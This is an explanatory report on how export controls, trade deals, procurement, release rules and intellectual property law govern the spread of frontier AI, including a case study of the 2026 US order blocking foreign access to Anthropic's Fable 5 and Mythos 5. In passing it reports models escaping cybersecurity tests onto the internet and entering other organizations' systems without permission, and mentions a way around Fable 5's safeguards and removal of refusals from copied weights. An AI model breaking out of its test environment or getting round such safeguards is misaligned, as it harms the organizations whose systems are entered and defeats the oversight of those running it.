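# Export controls, procurement, trade measures and intellectual property law as ways to govern the spread of AI capabilities

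## What can governments control besides the release of AI models?

Governments can regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, through release rules. These are laws, orders or agreements that set conditions on making a model available, such as testing or approval. Governments can also regulate the chips and training material developers need before release, and the government contracts and legal protection against copying they want afterwards. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to other countries. Trade measures, such as tariffs and bilateral deals, change the prices of those goods and who gets them. Intellectual property law governs the copying of models and of the works they learn from. Procurement conditions bind companies that want government contracts.

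The United States has relied most on export controls. It began restricting chipmaking equipment for China in 2019 and AI chips in 2022, then tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS. American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, reports in *Beyond Chips* that in 2026 the Trump administration went beyond hardware and restricted foreign access to two models made by the American developer Anthropic.

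### From chip design to customer

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed through every stage at which governments can apply these measures. The work began at other companies. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the graphics processing units (GPUs) that trained the model, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates Nvidia's most advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers three critical components in its *AI chip components documentation*: the silicon dies that do the calculating, the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, and the packaging that joins the two. Export controls on finished chips limit who can buy them, and export controls on chipmaking machines limit who can learn to make chips. Tariffs apply when a chip crosses a border.

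The chips then went into a data center at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, where the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for its largest training run up to then, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, identified them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, with 400,000 more to come. A customer abroad may use a chip in Texas over a network without the chip leaving the country. Such remote access fits awkwardly under laws written about shipments. Trade deals also determine where data centers are built. Egan describes a May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

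During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The processing work this takes is called training compute. For Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, Egan cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A developer without access to chips on that scale has to train a smaller model, train for longer or find a more efficient method. Copyright law is also relevant to training because much of the data belongs to someone else.

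A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer chooses whether to publish it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a hosted model, which means that it stays on servers, and customers send it questions and receive answers. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists access through ChatGPT, OpenAI's own programming interface, and the Microsoft and Amazon clouds, at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights and run them on their own machines.

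Release rules act at this point, and how much they can do depends on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. OpenAI let a limited set of organizations use Astra first. It had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, which means that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The general version refuses to write demonstration exploits for software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI planned to loosen that restriction for approved defenders within weeks. Only a host can make such adjustments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had the same underlying weights. They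 differed partly in their classifiers, which are separate filters that Anthropic runs around the model. A thief who copied the weights would not need to run these filters, and neither does a person who downloads an open-weight model.

Using a model also takes chips, because every request requires computation, called inference, to produce an answer. OpenAI uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips to serve a fast version of Astra, which generates text up to eight times faster than the standard mode, according to Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, on Nvidia's company blog. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have raised the demand for inference. A company short of chips may therefore train a strong model but lack the hardware to serve it to millions of people, or to run the experiments that lead to the next one.

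Governments are also customers for AI models, and they can refuse to buy or buy only on conditions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on the day Astra came out.

Some of an AI developer's customers are also its competitors, and they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers but no access to its weights. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a model of about the same performance. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly through distillation or informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties, but this belief is not proof of copying. Intellectual property law and developers' terms of service are the controls that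 apply most directly to distillation.

R1 is also an example of diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first reach it to others. Diffusion can happen without copying, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Research that Egan cites found that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs an eighth of the original compute after two years and a sixty-fourth after four. A limit on chips therefore only delays a developer from reaching a fixed level of ability, but it may keep the developer behind the frontier for much longer, because the compute used at the frontier keeps growing.

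### Why regulators turn to chips

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them does not reduce anyone else's, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) built the standard case for regulating compute on this contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of power. They also argued that sellers can deny hardware to a buyer, while nobody can keep a reader from using a published algorithm. Officials can measure and verify computing power, and a few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

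To count AI chips of different types, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, estimates that world capacity was 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outsiders' counts are still rough because chip companies do not consistently disclose sales, and most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two. A government that can demand sales records could count more accurately.

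The supply chain is concentrated at every step, though sources measure that concentration differently. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the market researcher TrendForce, gives a market share for all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars. Epoch AI measures how much of the world's packaging and memory supply the largest chip designers use, and estimates who owns the chips in data centers.

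| Step | Measure | Shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | World AI computing capacity, by designer of the chip | Nvidia 67%, Google 18%, Amazon 11% | End of 2025 | American Action Forum |
| Fabrication | Contract chipmaking, all chips | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
| Packaging and memory | Use of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together over 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
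| Chipmaking equipment | Value added, by region | United States 41%, Europe 24%, Japan 24% | 2024 | American Action Forum |
| Data centers | Ownership of AI computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The tightest chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. In February 2026, the Dutch company ASML was still the only maker of these machines, as Lahiri (2026) noted in *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*.

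Data-center ownership is a better guide than chip design to who can use computing hardware, because a chip designed by Nvidia may be in Abu Dhabi and belong to someone else. American Action Forum relies on chip-design figures when it claims that US firms control 96 percent of the world's computing capacity. Although the supply chain is concentrated, no single government controls all of it. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia, while TSMC and ASML are primarily under the authority of Taiwan and the Netherlands. US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, and American Action Forum notes that foreign suppliers have filled the gap when American ones withdrew.

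The advantage may also shrink with use, because a country cut off from a product has a reason to make it itself. According to Egan, China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund. SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce attributes that growth to consumer electronics, memory chips and the supporting parts of AI servers, and does not mention AI processors.

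### Three different aims

Much confusion about these levers comes from treating three aims as one. Most chip controls aim to keep a rival behind. Egan describes this aim as keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and denying China computing power that could bring military or strategic advantage. Such a policy can succeed even if the rival's models improve every year, as long as they stay behind. American Action Forum compares chip controls to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Those restrictions delayed the bloc's technology without preventing it, and the think tank expects chip controls to do the same.

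Keeping dangerous abilities from misusers is a different problem, because a misuser may be a criminal group or one person, in any country, and needs a single capable model rather than a national industry. Export controls on chips do little to stop someone who can rent a hosted model or run a downloaded one on modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models could be dangerous while using little compute. Safeguards on a hosted model suit this aim much better, as does a staged release, which gives businesses time to repair their systems before everyone has the model. But Astra's refusals do nothing to slow a Chinese laboratory that trains its own model.

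Governments may also want to change how domestic developers behave, for example by making them test more or guard their weights better. A ban on chip sales to China does not restrict what an American company trains at home, whereas procurement conditions and release rules can apply to that company directly. Governments could also regulate domestic use of compute for this purpose. Sastry and colleagues discuss having cloud providers report large training runs and requiring several parties to consent before a risky run begins, though they disagree on whether such measures are desirable.

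A single measure can combine the aims. The administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Those are concerns about misuse, and people in the United States could misuse the models too. The chip deal with the Emirates is meant to draw a partner away from China, but it also adds to the places where someone could train or run a powerful model, so Egan wants security conditions attached.

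### Five tests for comparing levers

Levers as unlike as a tariff and a copyright suit need common questions if anyone is to compare them:

- Whom does the lever reach? Procurement conditions reach companies that want to sell to the government and nobody else. Chip controls reach foreign buyers, but not a developer who already has the chips.
- How fast does it act? A host can change what its model refuses while customers are using it. A ban on chip sales leaves installed chips running, and they last for several years. The world's stock has grown so quickly, however, that the last two years of shipments make up most of it by Epoch AI's reckoning, so a buyer cut off today falls behind sooner than the life of the hardware suggests.
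- Can the government undo it? Washington announced caps on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025 and had rescinded them by July. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a chip industry that a rival built in response to controls will outlast them.
- How do people evade it? Smugglers move chips through third countries. Companies buy through subsidiaries and intermediaries, or rent computing power abroad. Evasion of a release rule may take no more than a copied file.
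- What does it cost, and who pays? Export controls cost American firms sales, compliance work and perhaps market share. They have also led close allies to call for computing power that does not depend on the United States. Sastry and colleagues add costs that do not appear in any company's accounts, namely threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips.

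## What do rules on model release achieve, and where do they stop?

Release rules can require developers to test for dangerous abilities or to report accidents. The European Union backs its binding duties with large fines. The US federal government offers a voluntary review, while California and New York have passed disclosure laws. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before the public can use them.

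| Rule | Who has duties | When they apply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners | None |
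| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in annual revenue | Since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China | Before public launch, in practice | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

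### What developers have to do

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the potential for serious harm on a large scale). It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Grok 4's training is estimated to have taken 64 times as many. According to the European Commission, a provider that learns it is developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and mitigate the risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to do so. Providers generally don't need approval before releasing a model. They decide for themselves that they have met their duties, and the Commission can check.

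The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For companies with turnover above €500 million, the percentage matters more than the fixed sum, because 3 percent of their turnover exceeds €15 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and can fine a provider just for refusing an information request. These powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters.

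The Commission may lack the staff to use all these powers. Its AI Office supervises these models, and a report by the policy group Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

The American order is voluntary, so it carries no penalty. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instructs security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer who volunteers gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners get access before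 the public so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Since the threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. The order also rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory license.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies know rules that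 their challengers have not seen.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not establish which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The label is somewhat justified, because the administration had used export law in June to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so a developer might reasonably doubt that it can refuse a voluntary review without consequences.

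California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties, with 72 hours for incident reports and a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it lets developers release a model without state approval.

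Congress may preempt, or override, both laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed a federal bill that would preempt only state laws on AI development, for three years. State rules on how companies train and test frontier models seem the most likely to be covered by that bill.

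China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closest to a license. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The official technical standard focuses on the text the service produces. The company must test the service with a bank of questions and show that it refuses the ones it should, many of which are political. This test reveals little about whether a model can break into computers. The measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

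### Effects so far

There is little evidence that these rules have delayed or changed particular releases, partly because most of the checking happens in private. The European Commission reports that since August 2025 its AI Office has received information from providers and held technical meetings to improve how they assess and mitigate risks. This is the regulator's description of its own work, and it does not show which safeguards a provider would have skipped otherwise.

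The American federal review is even harder to judge while its thresholds are secret. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra in September followed the sequence in the June order, but the company had rated the model "critical" and so had a reason to go slowly even without a government review. California's SB 53 has at least produced documents, such as the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025, though Anthropic had already had a public safety policy since 2023.

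The clearest case of a changed release predates all of these powers. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about training on its users' data. European law evidently affected where Meta released a model, but this protected nobody from misuse because the same weights were available elsewhere.

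The EU may make its first serious use of its new powers in response to accidents in testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests onto the public internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, and the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

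Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to the accidents that prompted the inquiry.

### Internal models, published weights and foreign developers

The dispute over the exemption comes from a general weakness of release rules: a developer can use a model without releasing it. The AI Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model "on the market". Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Yet an unreleased model can help build its successor, and it can be stolen. As the test incidents showed, it may also get out onto the internet during testing. SB 53 deals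 with part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives California information but no power to stop the use.

Release is the last point at which anyone can control an open-weight model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026. Anyone who downloaded them can copy the file, share it, run it offline and retrain the model to refuse less. If Moonshot later found a dangerous ability in K3, it could delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but all earlier copies would still work. Pressure on the sites that host the file would make it harder for casual users to find but would not affect copies on private machines.

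In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for very large models, but not for small ones that run on ordinary computers.

Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, whose developer can correct a mistake later. The federal review seems to get this backwards, because it excludes open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should cover them and attributes their exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The article also acknowledges that open models benefit businesses, which can adapt them to specialized uses and run them on their own machines.

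Even a mandatory American review would not have covered K3, because no US agency can inspect a laboratory in Beijing or order it to withhold a model's weights. The EU can fine foreign companies or shut them out of its market, but this gives it less leverage over a developer that gives its weights away and so has less European revenue to lose. China's filing rules bind Moonshot when it offers a service in China, but they mostly concern content. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to keep publishing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei: they give away the model, sell the products around it, and profit from customers' dependence.

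A government that cannot prevent publication abroad may try to restrict use at home. Tech Policy Press reports that in the summer of 2026 some American officials suggested they would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), an opinion piece on a technology blog, treated the idea of a ban as nonsense. A ban could keep Chinese models out of American companies' products, but it would not hinder a criminal who already has a copy of a model, or anyone outside the United States.

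### The US export control on model weights

For a short time, the United States had an export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added them to its control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, as part of a larger package called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies needed a license to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. The control affected developers who wanted to install a model in a foreign data center or give its weights to a foreign partner. Foreign customers could still use a hosted model, because the answers crossed the border but the weights did not.

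BIS exempted published weights, reasoning in its notice that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a license outweighed the risks at the time. The exemption also fits the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), BIS's general rules for civilian goods with military uses. These rules do not cover software that people have already distributed widely. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog connects this exception to First Amendment values of free access to information.

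A further exemption covered closed models weaker than the strongest published one, because guarding a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one. Oddly, these exemptions let an American company publish its weights to the whole world without permission, though it needed permission to send them to a single customer in a restricted country. A foreign developer could also narrow the American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

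The control was never enforced, so there is no evidence on how a license requirement for weights affects their spread. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Grok 4, whose estimated training compute was more than six times the threshold, came out two months later. The entry for weights, 4E091, stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, in a rule concerned mainly with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes uncertainty in that period about which elements of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

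### Are model weights speech?

Any American law that required a license to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means banning publication in advance or requiring permission for it. The best-known precedent for software concerns encryption. According to an article in Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export restrictions required permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the source code and the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the paper and the code were both speech. EFF, a civil liberties group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns.

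A judge may distinguish weights from source code, which programmers write for people to read as well as for computers to run. Weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can read an idea off them directly. The Lawfare article on Bernstein's case therefore treats them as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that a limit on transmitting weights is aimed at the dangerous abilities they provide and has nothing to do with any message. Courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

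The opposite argument, also published in Lawfare, is that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and show that its rule is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons would probably count as a compelling interest. But requiring a license for every model above some level of training compute might not be narrowly tailored, because compute is a crude guide to danger and the rule would cover many harmless models.

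In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take a middle position. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even so, they would class restrictions on open release and on access to hosted models as administrative prior restraints.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. A law with these protections could survive a court ruling that weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must act within a short, fixed period, must go to court to keep a ban in place, and bears the burden of proof. The court must decide promptly. Later cases added that the law must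 give officials clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a license arbitrarily.

If the Court's requirements applied to model weights, the government would have to publish its threshold, the agency would have to meet a deadline, and a judge would have to be able to review the decision quickly. The current federal framework has a time limit, but its thresholds are secret. Secret thresholds would be a serious defect in a mandatory scheme, and a developer might raise this in court if it could show that the review was voluntary in name only.

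Disclosure laws are less vulnerable to legal challenge, but they can still be challenged. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a law like SB 53 regulates a company's speech by compelling it to publish information. If a developer sues, the outcome may depend on how strict a standard the court applies.

### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal legislation on frontier AI. Much of it would apply well before release, while models are still internal and existing rules are weakest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, with evaluators stationed inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger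 model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Anthropic could gain from requirements that it can afford and a smaller competitor cannot, and the secret federal framework has already given large developers a head start in learning the rules. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can still catch dangerous models, so whether the plan would work is a separate question. Legislators could also reduce the advantage by exempting smaller companies, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. A harder problem is that an American law would not bind Moonshot or any other developer working in China.

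## What happened when export law was used to block a model?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government used export law to bar foreigners from both models, and it did not fully lift the restrictions until June 30. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

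### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program, because the model had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before releasing it. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5's deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

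Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the report to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the flaw serious, but Anthropic said it exposed only minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

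Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. He required a license for any export of either model, including its release to a foreign person inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details.

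The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Ordinary users had lost access to Fable 5 for more than 18 days, and the approved American organizations had lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

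### The legal mechanism

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

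Lutnick relied partly on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a section of the EAR about foreign military intelligence. The section, titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a license when an export carries an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines such use narrowly as developing, operating or maintaining military items to support an intelligence arm of the armed forces. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

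This section fits the order badly. It covers diversion, so BIS could reasonably require a license for a sale to a friendly country if the buyer might pass the item on. But Lutnick required one for every foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

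Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute expressly allows "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a license, which gives is-informed letters a firm legal basis. However, the power covers only technology that federal agencies have identified through a joint process, which must include a public comment period. Anthropic's models had been out for three days, so Commerce would have to show that agencies had already identified a category of technology that includes them.

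The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under the definition in BIS's *Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to India under the rule. BIS's *Deemed Exports* says the rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents.

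### Does answering a prompt export anything?

These powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order depended on whether Anthropic exports something when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might treat as the export: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that it might even lock out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

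Users do receive the models' answers. By law, technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be controlled technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that this theory can justify the order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to develop. The theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

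Foreigners lost access to the model, and BIS's earlier statements mostly count against calling access an export. BIS (2009) advised that selling computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, and that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. This may help explain why Anthropic had no nationality check ready. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could now quote that reservation in its favor.

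In a rule that revised its definitions, BIS (2016) explained that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a "release", because such access does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS also wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two exceptions that do not concern chatbots.

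Commerce's best reply is that distillation can give a foreign laboratory some of a model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The analogy applies only to users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

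A more practical weakness of the distillation argument is that distillation takes a great many answers from the model. The argument supports government restrictions on customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, but hardly on a Canadian programmer who wants help with a few lines of code.

Some members of Congress evidently thought that BIS lacked power over remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked this power, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has, but it is consistent with BIS's own earlier position.

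Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's legal basis was public, called the framework "facially plausible". The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's view is more convincing, at least for ordinary use of the models. The government could defend a control on weights, and perhaps one on particular answers, but neither would have required Anthropic to block every foreign customer.

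Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions, but the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. This protection may also apply to Lutnick's order, because Commerce cannot use § 4817, the statute he cited, against technology described in the same part of the sanctions statute. The Harvard essay, however, describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack.

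### The lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its platform and employed developers in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports.

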